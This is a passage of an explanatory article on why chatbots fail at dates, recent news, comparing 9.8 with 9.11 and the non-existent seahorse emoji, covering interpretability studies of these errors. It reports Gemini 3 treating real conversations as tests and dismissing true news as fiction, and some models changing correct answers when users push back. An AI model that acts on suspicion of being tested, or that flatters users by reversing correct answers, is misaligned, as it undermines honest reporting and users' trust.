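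### Gemini 3 and the "fictional" present

Gemini 3 treated the present date as false, whereas a model in the calendar questions had the date but failed to apply it. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day early and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025.

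Gemini replied that Karpathy was trying to trick it. He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it dismissed them as AI-generated, citing details in the thumbnails of Google's image results as proof. He then realized he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. With search on, the model found the date and apologized. According to Diplo's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training text ended in 2024. Karpathy thought his early version also had an outdated system prompt.

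Some doubt was reasonable. Without search or a correct date in its instructions, Gemini had only a user's word and some pictures to go on, and people sometimes test chatbots with fakes. But it had no good grounds for being so certain, since a publicly released model is nearly always used after its training text ends.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the released version of Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025, so an outdated prompt can't explain why the model's reasoning treated the date as fictional. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, she quotes the reasoning summary that Google displays to users, which called the task "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. The reasoning also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an invention. The edits showed no sign that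 the model had taken her reporting for fiction.

The problem still occurred in February 2026, with search on. One user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me," after a note that the search results were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president.

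When the user asked which language models were the most advanced, the chatbot described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as "speculative" in its reasoning. Asked about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". It took the correct date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. Asked about the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered whether the system clock might be wrong, then decided that the user wanted a forecast written as news.

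The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of wasted effort. These are one person's chosen examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They do show that a correct answer about 2026 is weak evidence that a model has accepted the date, since Gemini could report Hegseth's name from the search results while treating the whole situation as hypothetical. Search ended Karpathy's argument, but it doesn't always get a model to accept the date, because a model can explain away search results as easily as a user's photographs.

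One likely cause is that the training text ends before the present date. If it ends in 2024, any passage in it set in late 2025 is a forecast, fiction or a mistake. A network trained on that text will learn to associate such dates with invention, which is always right within the training text and becomes wrong only when people start using the model. The real news of 2025 and 2026 was also often surprising by the standards of 2024, which would make the model even more likely to treat it as fiction.

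Every model is trained on this kind of text, so it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 seems to have been unusually persistent in denying the date. Blair suspects that Google trained it too heavily on tests, so that it treated ordinary conversations as tests too. She found that the model could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a marker that the makers of a large public test put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data. This suggests that Google's training text included test material, though the model could also have learned the string from web pages that discuss it. Another suggestion is that Google trained Gemini to resist false claims that attackers plant in the text it reads, and that this made it too quick to reject true ones. Nobody outside Google has the evidence to choose between these explanations.

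A commenter on the February examples proposed telling the model during training that people will use it months after its training text ends, and that the news will then look strange. Google could also retrain it slightly every month with the new date. The Stanford results suggest that such training would easily change the year a model states. It is less clear whether it would also stop the model from treating the news as fiction, since none of the Stanford tests measured that.

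### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Even a model that accepts the present date has no information about events after its training cutoff unless it searches for them. On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the attack and suggested that any "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation. Marcus pointed out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

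*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training text of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026). When the center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on January 5, the chatbot searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It called the failure "a product defect" because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question calls for it.

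The comparison shows that an old cutoff is not enough to produce the denial. The cutoff may still have contributed, because a model that had learned about the capture in training wouldn't have needed to search. One answer from each date is also weak evidence. A second attempt on January 3 might have triggered a search, and OpenAI could have changed something by January 5 in response to *Wired*'s article.

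The decision not to search doesn't explain the wording either, because ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it couldn't confirm the news. Perplexity's answer did include a date, correctly describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but it then used that old fact to tell the user that the news was false.

Perplexity gave *Wired* a different explanation for its own failure. A spokesperson said the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it, which could have led to an answer based on old data.

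### Deciding when to search

Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so chatbots don't do it for every question. The model or a separate routing system first estimates whether the model's stored knowledge will be enough. If so, the model answers from its parameters. If not, the system runs a search and adds the results to the context, and the model answers from those. CJR notes that the companies don't publish how they make this decision.

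Breaking news is the hardest case for a model that has to decide when to search. If its training text ended in September 2024, it learned nothing about a raid in January 2026, so nothing in that text would show that its information about Venezuela is out of date. Much of the text describes Maduro as president, which makes the stored answer look well supported. The model then has to decide whether to search based on clues in the question.

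Wording does affect whether a model searches for an answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gave models questions that they couldn't answer from stored knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98–99% of those that contained a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent", but for only 77–82% of the rest. Mistral Small searched less often, for 34% of questions with a cue and 2% of those without. The study compared different questions rather than two versions of the same one, so the cue may not account for the whole gap. Still, adding "today" or "this week" to a question about the news is an easy precaution.

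Chatbots don't always run a search, even when a question plainly needs current information. In *Look It Up* (2025), models ran a search for 87.5% to 93.9% of such questions. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, answering one in eight from memory.

Products also differ in how often they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several systems, and GPT searched for 14% of them while Claude searched for 83%. Many of those prompts probably didn't need a search, so neither rate is wrong in itself. But someone who switches between the two may get one answer based on this morning's news and another based on last year's training text, with little in the wording to tell them apart.

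Making every chatbot search every time would prevent answers like ChatGPT's on January 3, but it would cause other errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) studied searches that can't improve the answer, for example because nobody knows it or because the question rests on a false premise. Irrelevant results can lead a model to answer when it should have said that it didn't know. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct date either, since AI Overview draws on search results and still got the year wrong.

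### The models of late 2026

Newer models have more recent training data. Claude Fable 5's training text runs to January 2026, the month of Maduro's capture, but it will contain little about an event so close to the cutoff. By December 2026 that model, too, is almost a year out of date, and it depends on its system prompt and on search for anything that happened after the cutoff.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that the major chatbots were searching the web for a steadily rising share of prompts on every kind of topic it examined, although they still searched more often for travel questions than for health questions. That should make flat denials of recent news rarer, but they had not disappeared by the spring. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT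 resisted the news about Maduro. A single transcript doesn't show how common this was, and it may reflect one long argument more than the answer most people would get.

The calendar error is easier to check because it depends on the time of year. As 2026 goes on, the training text, the system prompt and the user's calendar have more time to become consistent about whether 2027 is next year. In January 2027, anyone can ask the new models whether 2028 is next year, once with the date in the system prompt and once without it. The first word of the reply will be more informative than the conclusion, since ChatGPT and Claude both ended with the right answer in 2026.

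## Whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger

The order of 9.8 and 9.11 depends on what they represent. As a decimal, 9.8 is bigger than 9.11, because 9.8 equals 9.80. But version 9.11 of a program comes out after version 9.8, September 11 falls after September 8, and verse 9:11 in a book of the Bible follows verse 9:8. In 2024, many of the best chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger.

The question became famous after the Chinese television singing contest *Singer 2024* gave Sun Nan 13.8% of the online vote and the American singer Chanté Moore 13.11% in July 2024. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), some viewers thought Moore had the larger share, and one suggested asking AI. The Chinese chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying at first gave the same wrong answer. Two AI researchers, Bill Yuchen Lin and Riley Goodside, then drew attention on X to similar failures. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet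 and a Mistral model all answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. In a China Daily column, *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, Zhang (2024) counted eight wrong answers from 12 popular models.

Goodside thought people found the error shocking because developers had already fixed most of chatbots' bad arithmetic. He expected the same to happen in many other fields.

TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) gave an early hint that the ambiguity mattered. It reported that ChatGPT and Kimi both got the comparison right once users added "in terms of numerical value", which rules out dates and versions. But the users added those words after a wrong answer, and models often change an answer just because somebody questions it, as they did in the climate experiment Illingworth described. Putting the words in the first message would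 have been a cleaner test.

### Bible verses inside a small model

Better evidence came from Monitor, a tool that the research lab Transluce released in October 2024. It shows which neurons contributed to a model's answer and lets the user change them. It works on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download. In the talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt, one of the tool's makers, lists the 9.8 error among the "puzzling model behaviors" that the team used Monitor to study.

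A neuron is a small unit of the network that produces one number, its activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons of the kind Transluce studied, spread over 32 layers. Neurons acquire whatever roles they have during training, so Transluce first had to find out what each one responds to.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how Transluce labelled neurons. For each neuron, they collected the excerpts that produced its most extreme activations from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. A language model received 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the relevant tokens marked, and generated 25 possible descriptions of what they had in common. A second model used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new text, without seeing the original excerpts. The description that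 led to the best predictions became the label.

For example, one neuron had high activations on text about the eastern side of a region, such as the "eastern sierra" or the "east coast", and strongly negative activations on text about Portland and Puget Sound. The labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote by hand, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation between predicted and real activations.

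Researchers can use the labels to find all the neurons connected with a subject and ablate them, which means switching them off, usually by holding their activations at zero. The rest of the network runs as usual, without retraining or changes to its other parameters.

In *Monitor* (2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,280 comparisons of two decimals. It got 55% right, while guessing would get about 50%. It was right every time when the second number had only one digit after the point, so it must have scored below 55% on the rest. This fits the idea of competing readings, because with one digit on each side, as in 9.8 and 9.6, the larger decimal is also the later date, version and verse.

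They then ablated 500 neurons linked to Bible verses, about 0.1% of the total, and accuracy rose to 76%. Ablating random neurons instead changed little. A combined ablation, which covered more than the Bible neurons, helped only slightly more, with accuracy given as 77% in one part of the write-up and 79% in another.

An ablation can't teach a model anything, so Llama must already have been able to do many of the comparisons it got wrong. Something connected with the Bible neurons was interfering. The error therefore looks more like GPT-4.1's treatment of December 7 as a date in 1941 than like a lack of knowledge about decimals.

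Meng and colleagues cautioned that the model might not be reading 9.11 as a verse. The prompt activates many unrelated concepts at once, and these may distract the model, in which case removing any large group of them could help. The random ablation doesn't rule this out, because most randomly chosen neurons are probably inactive on a question about decimals. A better comparison would ablate 500 neurons that are just as active on this prompt but are unrelated to ordered lists.

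A neuron can also serve several purposes. Its label describes the texts that activate it most, but Choi and colleagues found that a neuron sometimes matters to an answer at activations well below its maximum, where the label may not apply. Some of the "Bible" neurons may therefore respond to any pair of numbers with a mark between them. The Bible would then matter less to the explanation, but the error could still come from a reading in which 11 comes after 8.

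The team also used the same comparisons to find the suspect concepts and to measure the improvement. A group of neurons chosen this way tends to look more important than it is, so the gain might be smaller on new pairs. Even after the ablation, the model got roughly one comparison in four wrong, so the errors may have other causes too.

### The same question in chat format and plain text

This model's answer can also change when only the text around the question differs. Chatbot software wraps each message in a chat format, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Users never see these markers, but they are part of the context.

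Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats, at temperature 0. The model nearly always chose 9.11 in the chat format and in a format that labeled the question Q and the answer A. It always chose 9.8 when the question was plain text followed by "Answer:".

Sandoval then looked for the part of the network responsible, and first suspected the markers themselves. Attention carries information from one token to another, and the markers accounted for 75.6% of its output in the tenth layer in the failing formats, compared with 59.4% in the working one. But raising or lowering that share had no effect on the answer.

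Next, he copied activations from a run that gave the right answer into a run that was about to give the wrong one. Copying an entire layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of the tenth layer corrected the answer, while doing the same in the ninth or eleventh layer did not. Copying the tenth layer's attention output from the failing run into the working one produced the error. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing this one component was enough to flip the answer in either direction.

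The tenth layer's attention has 32 parallel units, called heads. Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, and that no set of odd-numbered heads worked. He suggests that transformers, the type of network behind these models, may generally divide their work this way. This is surprising, because a head's number is little more than a label. The claim needs confirmation on other models and questions.

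The evidence for it is also thinner than the sample sizes suggest. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but at temperature 0, a thousand runs of one prompt are close to one result repeated a thousand times. A better measure of how far the finding extends is the number of different pairs he tried, which was five:

| Pair | Plain text | Question-and-answer format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Works |
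| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Fails |

The error appeared in only two pairs, and the repair fixed one of them. The second row also fits poorly with the Bible explanation, since 8:12 follows 8:7 just as 9:11 follows 9:8, yet the model answered correctly. One pair can't outweigh Transluce's 1,280, but it suggests that 9.11 may be an especially bad case, perhaps because it is also the usual shorthand for the attacks of September 11, 2001.

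The paper contradicts itself in places. It gives the error rate in the chat format as both 95% and 100%. Its appendix presents the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, but the main text reports that it always fails. A table of other models lists error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. It is still reasonable to accept that the format can change this model's answer, but not to rely on the paper for which plain format avoids the error or how other models compare.

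The two studies show that researchers can find parts of a network that favor one answer over another and change the answer by changing those parts. Both used the same small model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same error in 2024, but their parameters are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether the cause was the same.

### Is it the reading or the tokens?

A rival explanation is that the error comes from the way software splits numbers into tokens. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, describes how this would happen. The tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". Nothing in those tokens marks the 11 as hundredths or the last 9 as tenths. The model would then compare the final tokens and answer that 9.11 is bigger because 11 is more than 9.

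This probably explains why the mistake is so easy to make, but it can't be the whole cause. According to Ni, the Llama 3 models split numbers by a fixed rule, into groups of up to three digits, so "11" should be the same token in a chat as in plain text. Yet Sandoval got different answers from the two. Transluce's ablation also didn't change the tokens, and accuracy still rose by 21 points. The two explanations are compatible. Comparing 11 with 9 as whole numbers is the right method for version numbers, verses and days of the month, so models get plenty of training on it.

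Models also confuse numbers with strings when the tokens can't be the cause. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They chose that range because each number in it is a single token in the models they tested. A string such as 911 can be a quantity or a label, like the American emergency number. The numbers 200 and 100 are far apart as quantities but differ by one character as strings.

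The ratings reflected both readings. Numerical distance alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in them, and the number of differing characters accounted for about 21%. The share accounted for by differing characters fell to 16% when the prompt said the items were integers and rose to 31% when it said they were strings. Context therefore changes the balance between the two readings but doesn't remove either.

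Marjieh and colleagues also built a practical version, in which a model must choose the test tube whose concentration is closest to a target. If the target is 331 and the choices are 231 and 357, the right answer is 357, because it is 26 away. But 231 looks more like 331, and this kind of resemblance led models to make some wrong choices.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a related gap in Llama-3.1-8B. When one number was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, the model answered only 55% of comparisons correctly, yet a simple statistical test on its internal activations picked out the larger number 95% of the time. The activations contained information that often didn't reach the answer, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the comparisons correctly.

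Yuchi and colleagues add in a footnote that models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This seems to contradict the 55% accuracy Transluce found for ordinary decimals. The results most likely differ because the numbers tested were different. Yuchi and colleagues give the example of 570 and 580, and no other way of reading those numbers would reverse their order.

### Decimals and the models of 2026

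The leading models no longer make this mistake, at least in its famous form. Opper's poll *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?* put the question to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and all four answered correctly. Claude added that the common mistake is to treat the decimals like version numbers.

A model's training data may now include many articles about the error with this exact pair, so a right answer could come from memory. Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?* used a less famous pair, and all four models again answered correctly, though Grok's explanation wrongly put the 9 in 9.90 in the hundredths place. Neither poll included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and each counted only one answer per model.

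In a larger poll, Opper's *Which number is larger?*, 41 of 48 votes were for 9.9. The seven wrong votes came mostly from small or old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral Small was polled twice and gave each answer once. The page is undated, but it lists GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which places it in 2026.

Writing out the steps helps a model when it lines up the digits correctly. Llama 4 Scout began its explanation with the usual error, that 9.11 seems larger because 11 is greater than 9, then rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 and reached the right answer. GLM 4.7 Flash correctly wrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900 but then claimed that both had a 1 in the tenths place. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, included the misreading in its steps, reasoning that .11 is greater than .8 because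 11 is greater than 8.

The most recent problem in a leading product involved a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that this version failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79) and gave different answers to the same prompt. The user also reported that even the smallest GPT-5 model, on its lowest reasoning setting, got it right nearly every time. This is one person's report, but it fits the pattern that a little written work avoids the error.

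More reasoning doesn't always improve arithmetic, though. Ni tested Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of elementary number task, only one of which was comparing decimals. With minimal thinking, it got 92.5% right on numbers of ordinary length and 63.4% on longer ones. With high thinking, its score fell to 86.4% on ordinary numbers but rose to 85.0% on longer ones, and each answer used about 21 times as many tokens.

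Ni's totals don't show how often each model fails on decimals alone. The closest result is that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at or above 90% accuracy on decimal comparisons up to much greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. Ni still lists 9.11 > 9.9 as an error that state-of-the-art models frequently make. Opper's polls don't support that claim for the leading models of 2026, but they are too small to rule the error out.

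The question is still ambiguous, even though the answer has been fixed. In *9.9 vs 9.11*, a post on a model-comparison site, Zhu (2025) notes that the right answer depends on whether the numbers are decimals, software versions, or a chapter and verse, and that newer models assume decimals by default. That is the best guess for most people, but a programmer who is comparing two releases and asks only whether 9.9 or 9.11 is higher may now be told 9.9, the older release.

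## The seahorse emoji that does not exist

The question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" is unambiguous, and the answer is no. The Unicode Consortium, which keeps the standard list of characters that phones and computers display, has approved emoji of a squid, a lobster and a tropical fish, but never a seahorse. In autumn 2025, several leading chatbots answered that the emoji existed. They printed some other animal, pointed out the mistake and tried again.

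Tangermann quotes several of these replies in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. One from GPT-5 went through dozens of emoji and gave as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER" a unicorn followed by the words "stop brain". Claude Sonnet 4's reply offered a unicorn and then a wave, with an apology for not displaying emoji reliably, but still claimed that "there is definitely a seahorse emoji". Google's AI Mode answered that there is no seahorse emoji.

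GPT-5 sometimes reached the right answer eventually. In a test by the German technology site heise, described in *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, it repeatedly failed to settle on an answer before getting it right and suggesting a combination of two existing emoji. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly from the start.

Chatbots also sometimes contradicted their own correct statements. One user asked ChatGPT why language models think the emoji exists. It gave a sensible explanation, but then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have a seahorse, and began printing emoji of other animals. In another conversation, Claude 4 printed a unicorn and an octopus and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it answered that there was one after all and printed a wave emoji.

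Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first reports to October 2024 and the peak of the discussion to October 2025.

### The same answer every time

Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, investigated the failure in a 2025 blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* She repeatedly asked several models whether a seahorse emoji exists and required a one-word answer, yes or no. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes in every run. So did Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, whose answers varied only in capitalization.

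These models consistently gave the same wrong answer, that a seahorse emoji exists. Their answers became contradictory only when the models had enough space to try to print it.

Tangermann blames the models' tendency to please the user. That may explain why Claude 4 changed its answer when the user questioned it, but it doesn't explain Vogel's result well. A neutral yes-or-no question doesn't indicate which answer the user would like, so a tendency to please gives no reason to expect a yes every time.

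### Reading a model's favored token at each layer

To find out what happens between the "yes" and the wrong animal, Vogel used a method called the logit lens. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. For each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream passes through them in turn, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting false answers that builds on the logit lens, the stream x after layer ℓ is

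xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where a is what the layer's attention adds and m is what its neurons add. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the tokens' scores.

The logit lens applies this last step early. It takes the stream from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

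lens(xˡ) = softmax(W · Norm(xˡ))

Norm rescales the values, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result shows which token would be most probable if the network stopped at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a rough record of how the answer forms.

In an example from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Llama 2 translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. Its middle layers gave the English word "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese character, which became more likely only near the final layer.

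The method has limits, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted when introducing it in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. The lens may miss information in a layer that doesn't look like a preference for any token. It also uses a table made for the last layer, which suits early layers poorly. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, describes the readings from early layers as often just common or locally plausible tokens. The tuned lens, a later version, first learns to convert each layer's numbers into the form the last layer uses, and its readings agree better with the final output.

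Vogel found that readings from the later layers of Llama included "sea" and "horse" together with the beginning of an emoji. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, calls this a "seahorse + emoji" state and concludes that the network had correctly assembled the meaning it needed and failed only at the last step.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from reading the network's state, not changing it. Someone could test it more directly by removing the "seahorse" part of the state and checking whether the output moves from sea animals to some other emoji. The lens also requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used to check whether GPT-5 and Claude go through the same steps, though they likely do, since their wrong answers look similar.

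### How the nearest emoji gets printed

The same steps work for an emoji that exists. If the stream contains "horse" and "emoji", the final table has an entry that fits both, and the model prints a horse. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang, who describes the same process for the seahorse up to the last step. In his account, the network builds a state that means seahorse plus emoji, the final step compares it with every token, and the closest match is a fish.

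The score of each token measures how well its row in the table fits the stream. If the stream is roughly the sum of a "seahorse" part, s, and an "emoji" part, e, then the score of token i is also a sum:

zᵢ = wᵢ · s + wᵢ · e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token scores up to 5 points for matching "seahorse" and up to 5 for matching "emoji". The word "seahorse" scores 5 + 0 = 5, a unicorn emoji 2 + 5 = 7 and a tropical fish emoji 3 + 5 = 8. If those were the only tokens, the fish would have a probability of about 71% at a temperature of 1, and the unicorn about 26%. A seahorse emoji would have scored 10 and had a probability of about 84%, but it has no entry in the table.

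The probabilities always add up to 100%, even when every token fits badly, so this step cannot return "no match". The model could still write "there isn't one", but the text so far makes that unlikely, because an emoji usually follows "Yes, the seahorse emoji is".

Models produce different emojis because their training gives them different tables. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 often produced a unicorn, perhaps because it resembles a horse, while other replies contained fish, dolphins and dragons.

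"No matching token" is a slight simplification, because many models build an emoji from several tokens, each of which stands for part of its computer code. These models could in principle write the code of any character, including one that Unicode adds next year, but they have no training text that connects a code with a seahorse. Spicker treats the vocabulary as closed, so that a model can never produce an emoji newer than itself, which is too strong for these models.

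### Why the correction comes afterwards

The token is chosen after the last layer, so no later layer can check it. The next pass through the network is the first to process the text "the seahorse emoji is" followed by a fish emoji. The fish emoji appears many times in the training data in connection with fish, so "wait, that's a fish" is now a likely continuation, much like Claude's late correction about 2027.

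This late correction at least tells the user that the fish is wrong. But as Spicker points out, the model usually retracts only the choice of animal, not the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. That claim is still in the context, along with a failed attempt to show the emoji, so the model naturally tries again. The new attempt leads to the same state, which still matches no emoji. Because the failed emoji is now less likely to come up, the model produces the next best one instead.

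Once a reply contains several failed attempts, the model may produce more because it is continuing the pattern. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published one long reply that gives GPS coordinates for the emoji, announces success several times and includes a mock "Infinite loop error". By then the text reads like a comedy routine, and a text predictor tends to continue it as one.

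Models can also get stuck repeating themselves when no false claim is involved. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found that Google's Gemma 4 models fall into loops when listing every episode of a TV series or the 151 original Pokémon. Some prompts caused loops up to 95% of the time, and rewording them didn't prevent it. So although the false belief explains why a seahorse reply starts to repeat itself, some replies may never stop because of a more general weakness.

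Pre-training gives a model little practice at recovering from a wrong emoji. When a person introduces an emoji in the training text, the right one nearly always follows, and the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the model writes whole replies and receives a score for them. This exposes it to its own mistakes and could teach it to give up sooner on the claim that a seahorse emoji exists.

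Reasoning lets a model make its failed attempts before it answers. One user reported that GPT-5 with extended reasoning took almost two minutes to conclude that there was no seahorse emoji. Reasoning doesn't always work, though. In SeahorseBench, an informal test from September 2025, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b went into the loop during its reasoning, while Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first gave the wrong answer and then corrected itself to "no".

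### A false memory that people share

The missing token explains the unicorns and fish, but not why the models say yes in the first place. Plenty of people make that mistake too. On TikTok and Reddit, many insist that they remember the emoji and even used it. This is an example of the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. (He died in 2013.)

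Some people are certain that the seahorse was yellow, others that it was blue or red. If they were recalling a real picture, they should agree on its color. More likely, they know what an emoji of a sea animal looks like and fill in the rest. Some may also have seen a seahorse sticker in a messaging app. Many picked out one image on TikTok as the emoji they remembered, but a reverse image search found no earlier copy, so someone probably made it for the video.

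Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offered two explanations for the models' belief that the emoji exists. The models may have learned it from people who misremember, or people and models may both have made the same reasonable guess, since Unicode includes so many other sea animals. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

Training on false statements can produce false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted made-up facts in models. After training on many documents that treated a fact as true, a model could often use it to answer related questions, much as it would use real knowledge.

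However, the viral discussion is an unlikely source, because Know Your Meme dates it to October 2024, after the training text of both Llama 3.3 (December 2023) and GPT-5 (September 2024) ended. Older posts from people who misremembered the emoji could still have influenced the models.

The false details that models give fit guessing somewhat better than they fit learning one widespread false account. In one of several polls titled *Is there a seahorse emoji*, Opper recorded GPT-5 giving the emoji's code as U+1F99F and its year as 2018. That code belongs to the mosquito emoji, which does date from 2018. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.5 dated the seahorse emoji to 2020. The models agree that the emoji exists but disagree about the details, as people do about its color. If they had all learned the same false account, their details should match better.

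A more decisive test would use an equally plausible emoji that people have written little about, such as a swordfish. A model that also answers yes for the swordfish is probably guessing from the sea animal emojis that do exist. If it answers no, its "yes" for the seahorse has a more specific cause, most likely what people have written about that emoji.

Neither explanation accounts for the models' certainty. A guess based on other sea animal emoji should come with some doubt, but Vogel's models showed none. Training that rewards guessing over answering "I don't know" may have removed that doubt.

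### Whether newer models learned the example

In an Opper poll that included models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all answered that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. This is evidence against Spicker's argument that more factual training can't fix the failure because the fault lies in the model's output and not in its knowledge. These models still have no token for a seahorse emoji, but they don't need one to answer "no".

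GPT-5 again voted yes in that poll. It had the other models' arguments in its context but dismissed them for mixing up stickers and standard emoji. Opper also asked models to type the emoji and then say whether they had done so. GPT-5 took part twice. One time it printed a unicorn and answered yes, and the other time it answered no. GPT-5 Nano wrote out a code for an arrow and also answered yes.

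The better answers may come from text about the failure. In heise's 2025 test, Gemini and Meta AI already had information about Vogel's post, though they may have found it by searching. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, certainly used such text. In a March 2026 poll, it supported its "no" with Emojipedia, an online reference work that mentions the rejected proposal, and with a forum discussion of the chatbots' mistake. A model trained on such pages can answer correctly without searching, even if its developer does nothing special to correct the mistake.

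The question's fame can't fully explain the correct answers, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also answered no in one of the polls. o3 was released in April 2025, months before the question went viral. It listed the sea creatures that have emoji and found no seahorse among them. A model can therefore get this right by checking the information it learned in training, although one answer doesn't show how reliably o3 did so.

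Telling the two apart requires questions that are not already famous. Dylan Castillo used this approach in July 2026 on another well-known informal test, in which Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. According to Willison, Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and gave each of the 48 prompts to seven models three times. If developers had trained specially for the pelican on a bicycle, those drawings should have been better than the rest, but Castillo found no significant sign of this.

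That result doesn't carry over directly to the seahorse, because a single fact is much easier to learn from text than a skill like drawing. A model could read a hundred articles about the pelican without drawing it any better. The method would still work if plausible emoji that don't exist replaced the animals and vehicles. A model that had only learned the famous example would answer correctly that there is no seahorse emoji, but would still answer that there is a swordfish emoji. The test would also be worth running on GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than any model in Opper's polls.

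## Facts recalled in one direction only

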